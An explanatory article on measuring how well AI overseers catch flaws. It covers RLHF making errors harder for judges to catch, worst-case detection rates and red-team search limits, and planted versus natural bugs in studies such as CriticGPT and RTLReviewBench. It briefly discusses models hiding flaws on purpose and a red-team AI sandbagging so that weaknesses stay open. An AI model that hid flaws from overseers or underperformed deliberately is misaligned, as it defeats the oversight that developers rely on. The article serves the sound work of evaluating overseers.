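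The critique does not undermine the human measurements, since the judges did approve more of the trained models' errors. But it makes QuALITY weak evidence that a well-built RLHF process would have the same effect. Both studies suggest that the shift depends on how well the reward tracks correctness. When the reward could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the errors became harder to catch, and when it could, the model mostly learned to give right answers. This is only partly reassuring, because developers rely on overseers most for work that is hard to check, where rewards are also likely to be least accurate.

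*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF can make some flaws more common while raising ratings. After training, the evaluator gave its top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a large increase. In a test where the model acted as a shopping assistant, four kinds of misleading language became more frequent, including unverified claims and statements that are true but give a false impression. These results show that the mix of flaws changed, but not whether a reviewer looking for these flaws would find them harder to catch than before.

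### Fewer errors, but harder ones

A fall in the detection rate doesn't necessarily leave users worse off, because better models also make fewer errors. If a share $p$ of outputs are flawed and the overseer misses a share $m$ of those, users receive $p \times m$ undetected errors per output. This number can rise or fall with training. For the reviewer in the earlier example, the table gives the number of errors in 1,000 outputs before training and after two hypothetical kinds of training.

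| Model | Easy errors | Hard errors | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| Training removes errors in proportion to how often the reviewer catches them | 10 | 90 | 18% | **82** |
| Training replaces most easy errors with hard ones | 10 | 190 | 14% | **172** |

The two trained models have similar detection rates, but one exposes users to fewer undetected errors than before training and the other to far more. A tester therefore needs to measure both the error rate and the detection rate after training.

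Wen's models were closer to the last row, since their accuracy barely changed while the judges missed more errors. In the corrected rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, so undetected errors would have risen only if the miss rate had grown by a factor of more than 1.8. The judges in Wen's version of this setup approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training. Judges starting from that rate would have had to approve more than 85% after training for undetected errors to rise. Nobody measured whether this happened, but it would be a larger increase than the one Wen and colleagues found, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

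There is also a limit to how much harder-to-catch errors can increase the number that go undetected, because the overseer can at worst miss every error. If an overseer missed 41% of the old model's errors, a new model that makes less than 41% as many will leave fewer undetected, even if the overseer catches none. If the overseer missed only 5%, the new model would have to make less than a twentieth as many errors to guarantee this. A low miss rate can rise by a larger factor when the mix of errors changes, so a high score on the old model's errors is a poor reason to skip testing the overseer on the new model's.

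After a reviewer filters out errors, the more capable model usually still seems to be more accurate, but by less than the unfiltered error rates suggest. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions to 181 fairly easy maths problems. Before filtering, Gemma2-27B's share of correct solutions was 10.3 percentage points higher than that of the smaller Gemma2-9B. Among the solutions GPT-4o accepted, the gap was only 2.5 points, because GPT-4o was better at rejecting the smaller model's errors. Across the full sets of problems, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model in most cases. The models differed in capability and, as far as the study reports, none had been trained against GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show how large the gap would be after such training. It also counts every wrong answer equally, but a model with fewer undetected errors could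 still do more harm if those errors were more severe.

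## Worst-case mixes: the hardest flaw found and the hardest flaw possible

A developer who can't predict a model's errors, or who suspects that the model might hide flaws on purpose, will care more about the flaws an overseer is most likely to miss than about the overseer's average score. That developer needs a worst-case mix. The people or models who look for flaws to put in it are called the *red team*.

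Let $F$ be a set of possible flaws, and $d(f)$ the probability that the overseer catches flaw $f$ in a single review. The worst-case detection rate over $F$ is

$$D_{\min}(F) = \min_{f \in F} d(f).$$

The overall detection rate is a weighted average of these probabilities, so no choice of weights can make it lower than the smallest one. A tester who can choose any mix gets the lowest score by using only the hardest flaw. In the earlier example with obvious, moderate and subtle flaws, the worst-case mix contained only subtle flaws, and the overseer caught 20% of them. But that 20% is also an average, and the overseer might catch some subtle flaws half the time and others never.

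$d(f)$ can be between 0 and 1 only if the overseer's verdict on the same item varies, for example because different people review it or because a model's output is partly random. If the overseer always gives the same verdict on a given item, a single miss brings the minimum to zero. It is then more informative to treat each kind of flaw as one member of $F$ and let $d(f)$ be the share of flaws of that kind that the overseer catches.

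"Worst case" can also mean an average of the worst results for each task. For models such as image classifiers, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines both the worst result over every possible input and an averaged version. The averaged version takes the worst result among slightly altered copies of each ordinary input, then averages over the inputs. In an overseer test, this means finding the hardest flaw for each task and averaging how often the overseer catches those flaws. If it catches them 0%, 40% and 80% of the time in three tasks, the average is 40%, but the worst result is 0%.

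### The severity floor and the effort limit

Adding flaws to $F$ can lower the minimum but never raise it, so with a large enough set almost any overseer scores zero. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows how quickly this can happen with five methods for protecting classifiers against altered inputs. Every method had an average accuracy above 69%, and the best method's lowest accuracy in any test was 30.7%. But when a model got credit for an input only if it classified all 660 altered versions correctly, accuracy fell to zero for all five methods.

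The flaws that most easily slip past an overseer are often trivial. A reviewer of a 5,000-line program will probably miss a misspelt word in a comment every time, and that doesn't matter. The tester therefore needs to set a *severity floor*, the least harm a flaw must be able to do to count, and take the minimum only over flaws that meet it.

Engineers who inspect structures for cracks similarly focus their tests on the largest crack an inspector might miss, according to guidance on AFGROW, a website about crack growth in aircraft structures. The smallest crack an inspector can find matters less, because the structure can tolerate small cracks until the next inspection.

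Test items below the floor can make a system look much worse than it is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written to test whether models break their providers' usage rules. Two models had failed on more than 80% of the requests about political activities. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that a helpful answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

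Raising the floor shrinks the set, so the worst-case rate can only rise or stay the same. A tester who adjusts the floor after seeing the results could keep raising it until the overseer passes, so the tester should set it in advance.

Even among severe flaws, the minimum detection rate may be zero if unlimited skill and effort can go into hiding them. Suppose an overseer checks reports on experiments but can't see the raw data. If a false report looks exactly like a true one, the overseer will flag both equally often, so its detection rate on that flaw will equal its false-alarm rate on the true report, which is close to zero for a careful overseer. The developer should probably fix this weakness by giving the overseer the data. But every overseer without the data has the same weakness, so the minimum doesn't help the developer choose between them.

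The definition of $F$ therefore has to include who makes the flaws, how much time they have, what they know about the overseer and how many attempts they get. An overseer that catches 40% of the hardest flaws one programmer could make in an afternoon is much weaker than one that catches 40% of the hardest flaws ten specialists could make in a month. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that success rates for attacks on a model are only comparable if testers specify what counts as success, which goals the attackers have and under what conditions they work.

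### When the red team misses the hardest flaw

Nobody can try every flaw in a set like this. If the red team tries only a subset $R$, then

$$\min_{f \in R} d(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in F} d(f),$$

because the hardest flaw may lie outside $R$. The lowest rate the red team finds is therefore at or above the true minimum, which makes the overseer look better than it is. A high catch rate could mean that the overseer is strong or that the red team is weak.

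Uesato and colleagues showed how large this error can be by retesting published defences for image classifiers with a stronger search. On one set of small images, the original evaluation gave 75% accuracy for a defence called PixelDefend and 47% for adversarial training. The stronger search brought PixelDefend below 10%, but the lowest limit it established for adversarial training was still 47%, so PixelDefend was much worse despite having looked much better. Another defence, on a different set of images, fell from 75% to zero. The same problem appears with language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest failure rate of existing defences averaged 21.7% in fixed tests and 41.8% in tests that adapted to each defence.

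A simple calculation shows how a small search can miss a serious weakness. Suppose the overseer almost never catches a share $q$ of the flaws in $F$, and the red team tries $n$ flaws at random. The chance that it finds at least one of these is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in 1,000, the chance is about 10% with 100 tries, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for the chance that the riskiest of $n$ future queries to a model will exceed a given level of risk. A skilled red team should do much better than random tries, but how much better is hard to know.

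A small search may be enough to estimate what a larger one would find. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many queries was to make a model misbehave, and found that the highest probability in a sample grew predictably with the size of the sample. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest values, on logarithmic scales, and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

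A tester could similarly plot the lowest catch rate found so far against the number of flaws tried. If the curve is still falling when testing stops, the true minimum is probably lower. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the minimum has been found, because the forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that all the queries come from the same source. A red team with a new idea is in effect drawing from a different source, and its next flaw may be far harder to catch than any already tried.

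The red team also has to choose between breadth and depth. The Stanford AIMS Lab compares a strategy that covers many kinds of attack with one in which five experts spend ten hours each on a single kind, and concludes that neither is better in every respect. A broad search is less likely to overlook a whole kind of flaw, while a deep one gets closer to the hardest flaw of each kind it covers. Testers would help readers by listing the kinds of flaw that nobody tried.

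Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the search would have found a weakness if there had been one. A tester can partly check this by giving the red team a deliberately weakened overseer, for example one told to ignore errors in units of measurement. If the red team doesn't find that weakness within its normal budget, its failure to find any in the real overseer is little evidence that there are none. If it does, the tester has learned that the red team can find weaknesses of about that size and kind, though the real overseer's may be narrower.

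### When the lowest score is partly bad luck

The measurement of each flaw's catch rate introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a red team collects 50 flaws, the overseer truly catches each one 70% of the time, and it reviews each one 10 times. No flaw is harder than any other. The number of catches for each flaw follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of 4 or fewer catches is 4.7%. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 50 flaws is

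$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{50} \approx 91\%.$$

On average, the lowest score among the 50 is about 3.6 out of 10. A tester who treats it as the worst-case detection rate will report about 36% for an overseer that catches each flaw 70% of the time.

The remedy is to test the selected flaws again on fresh reviews and leave the original reviews out of the estimate. With 100 fresh reviews, a flaw with a true rate of 70% will usually score within 9 percentage points of that rate. If the tester does only 10 fresh reviews and pools them with the original 10, the average is about 53%, which corrects only about half of the error. The new reviews must also be independent of the old ones. People who have already seen the flaw might remember it, so the tester needs new human reviewers, but an AI overseer can review the item again as long as it has no record of its earlier verdicts.

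Retesting only the flaw with the lowest score can miss a harder one that the overseer happened to catch more often in the first round. Suppose the overseer catches 49 of 50 flaws 70% of the time and the other only 30% of the time. If the tester retests every flaw that the overseer caught at most 5 times in 10 reviews, the hard flaw has a 95% chance of being included, along with about seven ordinary ones. At 100 new reviews each, this takes about 800 reviews on top of the original 500. Reviewing all 50 flaws 100 times each would take 5,000.

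Choosing the lowest score from the retest brings back a little of the bias. If eight flaws each had a true rate of 70% and got 100 reviews, the lowest score would typically be about 63%. The tester can avoid this by testing the final choice once more, or by reporting the average over all the flaws selected in the first round.

However, fresh reviews don't remove errors in the scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that truly fail 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. In an overseer test, the scorer might not recognise correct reports of a certain flaw because they describe it in unexpected words. That flaw will seem unusually hard in both the first round and the retest. So somebody should read the reviews of the selected flaws to check that the overseer really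 missed them.

A similar problem arises when testers count the best of many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method of attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method was tried 392 times on each request, and the second only once. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

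The right number of tries for an overseer depends on how developers will use it. If a model can submit its work only once, the single-review rate is the relevant measure. But if the model can resubmit after every rejection, a flaw that the overseer catches 90% of the time has an 88% chance of getting through at least once in 20 independent submissions. A tester can report either figure, but one overseer's single-review rate and another's rate over many submissions are not comparable.

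The two errors bias the result in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Selection noise depends on the number of flaws and reviews, while the error from incomplete search depends on the red team's skill. Retesting the flaws leaves only the search error, so the result is an upper limit on the true minimum, apart from ordinary sampling error.

### The argument for worst-case tests

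Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt argued for this kind of test in 2023, reasoning that if the strongest attempt to make bad work look good to an overseer fails, the overseer is adequate for that model in that setting. The test's main users are AI control researchers, who study how to use models safely even if the models are trying to cause harm, and developers who run sabotage evaluations. The bugs that contractors collected adversarially for CriticGPT are a related case.

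To apply the argument, a tester has to decide when an attempt has failed. NASA faces the same question when it tests inspectors who look for flaws in materials. Under its standard method, an inspector has to catch the flaws in 29 out of 29 specimens to show with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of flaws of a given size. If the true rate were 90%, an inspector would catch all 29 only 4.7% of the time. An overseer would meet the same standard for the hardest flaw the red team found if it caught that flaw in 29 out of 29 fresh reviews, but this would not show whether it catches flaws the red team did not find.

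What a developer may claim from such a result depends on three premises, and each is open to an objection.

A red team's failure to find a flaw is evidence of a strong overseer only if the attempt was competent. The red team may have been bad at its job or, if it is an AI model, may have held back on purpose so that the weaknesses stay open for later. Testers can give the red team advantages that a deployed model would lack, such as more time or more information about the overseer, and check whether it finds flaws in a weakened overseer. They can also train a model to do the red-team task instead of relying on its cooperation. These steps make a strong overseer the more likely explanation for a failed attempt, but they can't rule out an approach that nobody thought of. They are also less convincing when the red-team model is more capable than the people checking its effort.

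**The test flaw is no easier to spot than the feared one.** If it is easier to spot, the overseer may catch it and still miss the flaw the developer fears. Testers have to use flaws whose presence they can confirm, and the properties that let them confirm a flaw may also help the overseer notice it. To avoid this, they can look for a stand-in that is just as hard for the overseer to spot but easy for them to verify because they have information the overseer lacks. Suppose a developer fears that a model's literature reviews will leave out evidence against a favoured conclusion. The testers could use an older question for which experts have already compiled the contrary studies, and give the overseer only the kind of information it would have on a new question.

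Nuclear engineers rely on a similar premise when they test inspections on pieces of steel with deliberate defects. Guidelines from ENIQ (2011), a European network for inspection in nuclear power plants, recommend identifying the combinations of location, orientation, roughness and size that are hardest to detect. If the inspection can find those defects, the engineers infer that it can find the others in its scope. They need far fewer test pieces this way, but the inference only holds if they correctly identified the hardest defects.

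That can be difficult even with steel. A standard from ASTM (2023) warns that an inspector who can detect a flaw of one size won't necessarily find a larger one. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) acknowledges that trials often give only limited information, because it would take too many defects to show statistically that an inspection finds every kind. It therefore asks for a written justification of why the results would also hold for the other possible defects, based on evidence such as physical reasoning, validated mathematical models and field experience. Testers of AI overseers can write such a justification too, but they have no theory comparable to the physics of ultrasound for predicting which flaws are hardest to find, so they have to rely more on trying many different flaws.

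**The setting matches deployment.** An overseer may be more alert in a test, especially if half the items have flaws when in practice only one in 10,000 does. It may also have more time per item, better tools or shorter documents to read. To reduce these differences, a tester can use the actual model and tasks, keep ordinary working conditions, and mix the flawed items into the overseer's normal workload without telling it which they are. This is expensive if flaws must be rare, since including 29 flawed items at a rate of one in 1,000 would take 29,000 items. A tester can use a higher rate, but should then check whether the catch rate changes as flaws become rarer.

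A test that matched real use may also stop matching it later. ENIQ treats a successful trial as valid only while the conditions that significantly affect detection stay within defined limits. For an AI overseer, these conditions would probably include the versions of both models, the overseer's instructions, the type and length of the work, and the time available for each review. If the developer changes one of them substantially, someone has to repeat the test or give good reasons why the old result still holds. ENIQ also warns that if inspectors learn where the defects are in a test piece, the results may lose their validity and the money spent on making the piece may be wasted. The same could happen if a developer trains the overseer on the flaws from one test and reuses them in the next.

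## Evidence that planted flaws can be harder than natural errors

A red team can build a worst-case mix only if it can make flaws that overseers find hard to notice. Studies of code review and software testing suggest that careful people can do this, since overseers caught fewer of their planted flaws than of the real ones. But in both fields, somebody had already found the real flaws, which makes them an easy sample of natural errors.

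### Bugs written to get past a critic

The best-documented case is the set of bugs that contractors added to Python code written by ChatGPT, to train and test CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors an AI critic to try their bugs on and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule. It also updated the critic twice during the work, so contractors designed some bugs to get past ChatGPT and others to get past an early CriticGPT.

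The rule is a fairly mild filter. If the critic catches a bug with probability $c$ on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability

$$1 - c^3.$$

A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time, and one that it catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time. Suppose a contractor's first drafts contain equal numbers of each kind, so the critic catches 70% on average. It would catch 59% of the bugs that pass. If the rule had required the critic to miss a bug all three times, almost all the bugs that passed would be the harder kind, and the critic would catch about 50% of them. The CriticGPT bugs are therefore harder than a contractor's first ideas, but probably far from the hardest those contractors could have written.

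McAleese and colleagues report that the procedure made the bugs noticeably subtler for both AI critics and the research team. They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests the edits left no obvious trace.

The team compared these inserted bugs with its second test set, the bugs raters had caught during ordinary work. Contractors wrote critiques of code from both sets, and other contractors judged whether each critique was comprehensive, meaning it left out no clear and severe problem. Human critiques were comprehensive less often on the code with inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average, so trivial slips can't explain the low scores.

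But the second set contained only errors that had been caught, which tend to be easier to find than the rest. The inserted bugs could be harder to find than the errors in this set but no harder than the average ChatGPT error, or even easier.

An appendix to the CriticGPT paper describes an experiment on natural errors that were identified by tests, so no one had to notice them first. The team had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming-competition problems many times, then selected one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions from an early critic model gave them only a small, statistically insignificant advantage. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic struggled because it had only one attempt at each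 critique, while finding the solutions had taken many.

The kind of critic that does well on planted bugs can therefore fail on natural errors in hard problems. The experiment doesn't give a detection rate comparable to the others, because choosing between two programs is a different task from finding a bug in one. It also isn't representative of ordinary use, since the team picked problems hard enough to challenge its contractors.

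### Flaws hidden in summaries

Two years earlier, another OpenAI team had asked people to write misleading text for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Each question in the study asked for a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. A model wrote one summary, a person wrote another honestly, and the same person wrote a third that deliberately contained a hard-to-detect flaw. Reviewers listed as many flaws as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model and could adopt any they agreed with. Each question had six reviewers, one for each combination of summary and condition, and none had seen the passage before.

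The people who wrote the misleading summaries also wrote down the flaw they had hidden, and later checked whether reviewers had found it. Reviewers working alone found it 27% of the time, and those with AI help found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point gain has a standard error of about 7 points. On summaries in general, including those the model had written, the model's help led reviewers to report about 50% more flaws.

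The two results can't be compared directly, because the first is a detection rate for known flaws and the second is a change in the number of flaws reported. Nobody knew how many flaws the model's summaries contained. So the results don't show that assistance helped more with planted flaws, even though 45% is two-thirds more than 27% and the second increase was 50%. Suppose reviewers report one flaw per summary without help and 1.5 with it, which is also an increase of 50%. Their detection rate rises from 50% to 75% if each summary has two flaws, but only from 10% to 15% if each has ten.

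The two results also cover different kinds of flaw. A hidden flaw had to be something the writer thought would mislead a reader. Reviewers of the model's summaries could report any kind of flaw, and most of the extra flaws they reported with help were minor. Some of the reports may also have been wrong. On the misleading summaries, the writers judged 73% of the unassisted reports and 71% of the assisted ones to be valid. No one who knew the flaws in the model's summaries did an equivalent check.

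For the same reason, the study can't show whether the planted flaws were harder to find than the natural ones. Unassisted reviewers reported at least one flaw in 54% of the model's summaries, twice the 27% rate for planted flaws, but finding any flaw is easier than finding a particular one. If a summary has three flaws and a reviewer independently has a 27% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 61%. So reviewers could do better than 54% on the model's summaries even if the flaws in them were as hard to find as the planted ones. With AI help, reviewers reported flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, which suggests that unassisted reviewers had missed every flaw in many of them. To compare the two kinds of flaw, the team would have needed a thorough list of the flaws in each model-written summary before the reviewers saw it.

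### Hand-seeded faults in software testing

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before they had AI reviewers. To compare testing methods, they need programs with known faults. Real faults are scarce, so they often "seed" faults by hand. In this research the overseer is a test suite, a collection of inputs with known correct outputs. It detects a fault if the faulty program gets at least one output wrong.

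Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, checked whether seeded faults give realistic results. They used eight programs that other researchers had studied for years. One, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults that engineers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven were much smaller, and ten people had seeded them with faults meant to be as realistic as possible. For each program, Andrews and colleagues assembled 5,000 suites of 100 randomly chosen tests.

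No program had both real and hand-seeded faults, so the study compared both kinds against faults made by applying the same small automatic edits to every program, such as replacing one operator with another or deleting a statement.

| Programs | Source of the known faults | Automatic edits caught, on average | Known faults caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Real faults | 75% | 77% |
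| Seven smaller programs | Seeded by hand | 90% to 99% | 63% to 93% |

On Space, the suites caught about the same share of the real faults as of the automatic edits. On the other programs, they caught an average of 22 percentage points fewer of the hand-seeded faults than of the edits, with gaps ranging from 6 to 34 points. On average, 14% of the available tests caught a given real fault in Space, while 3.5% caught a given hand-seeded fault. Stronger tests for Space don't seem to explain this, because individual tests generally caught fewer of the automatic edits there than in the smaller programs. Andrews and colleagues conclude that hand-seeded faults make test suites look less effective than they are.

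However, much of this gap, and perhaps all of it, could come from how the seeded faults were filtered rather than from people being good at hiding faults. The researchers who originally collected the seeded faults discarded about 38% of them as too easy, because at least 350 tests caught each one, and another 18% as too hard. If we put both groups back and assume that no test caught the hard ones, the easy ones would need an average catch rate of about 33% to raise the overall average to the 14% for real faults. That is high but possible, since 350 tests were already 6% to 33% of the tests available, depending on the program.

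The real faults are a selected group too, because engineers had already found them. All of them come from one program, as Andrews and colleagues acknowledge.

A follow-up study shows that filtering out easy flaws can by itself change a result. Andrews, Briand and colleagues (2006), in *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, used Space again to study how fault detection depends on coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests exercise. They first used all their automatic edits, then only the hard ones (caught by fewer than 5% of tests) or the very hard ones (caught by fewer than 1.5%). With all the edits, detection rose fairly steadily with coverage. With only the very hard ones, much of the gain came in the last 10 to 20 percentage points of coverage. Two earlier studies that left out easy faults had reported similar patterns.

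The program and the tests were the same throughout, so the choice of faults alone changed the practical advice. An engineer who saw only the very hard faults would conclude that a test suite with moderate coverage is nearly worthless. Andrews and colleagues suggest that testers look at a sample of real faults from a finished project and discard easy planted faults until tests detect both sets at similar rates. They add that if a team reviews its code thoroughly before testing, the remaining faults will probably be hard, so a harder planted set would be more realistic.

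### When the mix changes which overseer looks better

So far the mix has changed how well an overseer scores. It can also change which of two overseers scores higher, which matters more to a developer who is choosing between them. If overseers A and B detect fractions $a_i$ and $b_i$ of the flaws in stratum $i$, the difference between their overall detection rates is

$$D_A - D_B = \sum_i w_i \,(a_i - b_i).$$

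If A is better in every stratum, no choice of weights can put B ahead. But if each is better in some strata, the ranking depends on the weights, as when A catches 80% of logic errors and 30% of all other errors, and B catches 60% of both.

| Mix | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% logic errors, 20% other errors | **70%** | 60% |
| 60% logic errors, 40% other errors | 60% | 60% |
| 40% logic errors, 60% other errors | 50% | **60%** |

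An overseer trained on planted flaws could easily end up like A, because training rewards it for finding the kinds of flaw that the planters favour. This seems to have happened with one version of CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues first trained with reinforcement learning alone. It missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match it. But on the bugs that raters had caught, this version's critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The team found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

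This reversal is suggestive, but the type of bug may not be its only cause. The team measured whether critiques mentioned the specific bug when bugs were inserted, but measured comprehensiveness when bugs were caught. The critic had also become more cautious. It made fewer false claims but missed more real problems, which would lower its comprehensiveness on any mix of bugs. The production version of ChatGPT had also received more training than the critic. The critic did better on both sets than a version of ChatGPT with training closer to its own.

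The final CriticGPT also did better than ChatGPT on both. It generates 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picks one using a score that rewards both quality and the number of problems raised. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse on both inserted and caught bugs, according to an automated evaluation with GPT-4. The critic learned skills from the planted bugs that carried over to natural errors, but it probably also learned from them which errors to ignore.

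The advantage of AI critics over people also depended on the type of bug. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On caught bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. (The 63% in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), is how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's on caught bugs.) These figures are preferences, not detection rates, so they also reflect style, false claims and petty complaints.

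Part of the difference could come from CriticGPT's training on similar inserted bugs. But ordinary ChatGPT, which had no such training, also caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did. The models should have been at a disadvantage, because contractors had checked many of the bugs against an AI critic and none against a human reviewer. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked knowledge of particular software libraries. A developer who looked only at the inserted bugs might rely on the model for all code review, but the results on caught bugs give less support for doing so.

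A study of software testing found a sharper reversal. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) compared eight methods of ordering a program's tests so that faults show up early. It scored each method on 357 real faults from five Java projects and on thousands of automatic edits to the same projects. At each step, one method runs the test that reaches the most code not yet covered. This method ranked first on the automatic edits, scoring 0.897 out of 1, and last on the real faults, scoring 0.583.

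Across all eight methods, the two rankings agree on 16 of the 28 pairs, when chance alone would give 14. Most of the disagreement comes from that one method, and without it the rankings agree on 16 of the remaining 21 pairs. The differences between methods on real faults were not statistically significant, so luck may have contributed to the reversal. When Luo and colleagues took the tests' running time into account, the two rankings agreed on which method came first and which came last.

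Their results also show that a set of planted faults can roughly match the average difficulty of real faults and still favour the wrong method. After the team removed trivial and redundant edits, the average score on the planted faults was within about 3% of the average on real faults, but the two sets ranked only 13 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order. This can happen when the two sets are hard for different reasons.

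Checking that planted flaws look realistic is not enough, because a set of realistic flaws can still have an unrealistic mix. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the model's errors as more plausible than those of real students. But 68% of the model's errors were faulty conditions or mistakes at the boundaries of a range, such as stopping a loop one step early. The students' errors were more varied, and 28% of their programs fell into a catch-all "other" category. An overseer that was good at checking conditions and boundaries would do well on the model's errors, but that result would be weak evidence of how well it handled other kinds.

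### Code review since CriticGPT

The CriticGPT results describe models from 2024 reviewing short pieces of Python that weren't part of a larger project. Maja Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, described OpenAI's newer code reviewer in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). According to Trębacz, the reviewer checks every code change that OpenAI's developers propose internally, over 80% of their reactions to it are positive, and it does significantly better when it can see the whole project instead of only the changed lines. Developers' reactions aren't enough to calculate a detection rate, though, because they don't include the problems the reviewer misses.

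Real use also revealed complications that fixed benchmarks had not. One possible problem is that the reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model, so they may share blind spots. In a written account with the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) present automated review as a defence against both accidental and intentional bugs. A test with only one kind of bug would not measure how well review defends against the other.

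Newer work also uses models instead of people to plant bugs. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that their inserted bugs were quite different from natural model errors, and suggested training models to insert bugs in the hope that these would be closer to a model's own mistakes. *Tricky²* (2026) takes the simpler approach of prompting two models, GPT-5 and an open model from OpenAI, to add bugs to programs that already contain human ones. Each model must add exactly one bug of a type on a fixed list and leave the human bugs in place. The list therefore limits which kinds of error can appear, regardless of the mistakes the models would make on their own. The researchers would have preferred natural model errors but considered it infeasible to collect enough of them, partly because there is rarely a record of which code a model wrote.

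Some planted bugs are easier to catch than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, AI reviewers of hardware designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs that a program had planted, each with a single small edit.

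## Evidence that planted flaws can be easier than natural errors

The planted bugs in that hardware test take almost no effort to make. A program changes one small thing in a correct design, such as an operator or a comparison, and can repeat this thousands of times. It isn't designed to hide the changes, whereas the people who wrote bugs for CriticGPT tried to hide theirs. In several comparisons, overseers found flaws like the program's more easily than real ones.

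### Real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs

In *RTLReviewBench*, a reviewer reads a specification and one module of hardware code, and has to judge without running the code whether it meets the specification. The benchmark has two faulty modules for each of 42 designs. One is an AI model's failed attempt to write the module, and the other is the correct module with a single automatic edit. Both have the same specification and correct module, so any difference in miss rates can't come from planting the bugs in simpler designs.

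Twelve models each reviewed both faulty versions, which makes 504 reviews of each kind of bug. They missed the bug in 28 reviews of real bugs (5.6%) and 9 reviews of planted ones (1.8%). A greater tendency to reject code in the planted set doesn't explain this difference, because the models also reviewed the correct modules alongside each set and wrongly rejected 22.0% of them with the real bugs and 20.6% with the planted ones. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, made 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on planted bugs, but without it the miss rates are still 4.1% and 1.1%.

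However, the 504 reviews are weaker evidence than 504 independent reviews would be, because they come from only 42 designs and models tend to miss the same bugs. One very subtle bug could add up to 12 misses. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but its test treats the 504 pairs of reviews as independent. It would be safer to count how many models missed each bug and compare those counts across the 42 designs. For individual models, the differences in accuracy between the two sets were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

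The real bugs in this comparison also come from one model family, Qwen2.5-Coder. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors in mathematics were harder to catch, so bugs from a more capable code generator might widen the gap. The gap could also narrow if another generator tended to make simple slips.

The paper suggests that a single edit leaves one visibly wrong symbol in otherwise correct code, whereas a model's own bug is in code that the model generated to look right. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. In the full planted set of 50 designs, some kinds of edit were also much harder to notice than others.

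| Automatic edit | Planted bugs missed |
|---|---|
| Exchanging the two outcomes of a conditional | 6 of 120 (**5.0%**) |
| Reversing the signal that triggers a reset | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |
| Changing a number by one | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |
| Reversing an equality test | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |
| Replacing one operator with another | 1 of 168 (0.6%) |
| Swapping logical operators | 0 of 132 (0%) |

If the tester had only swapped the outcomes of conditionals, the miss rate would have been 5.0%, close to the 5.6% for real bugs. The models missed too few planted bugs to rank the kinds of edit with confidence, but three kinds that they almost never missed made up 70% of the planted set and clearly account for much of the low overall miss rate.

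### Wrong labels and wrong reasons

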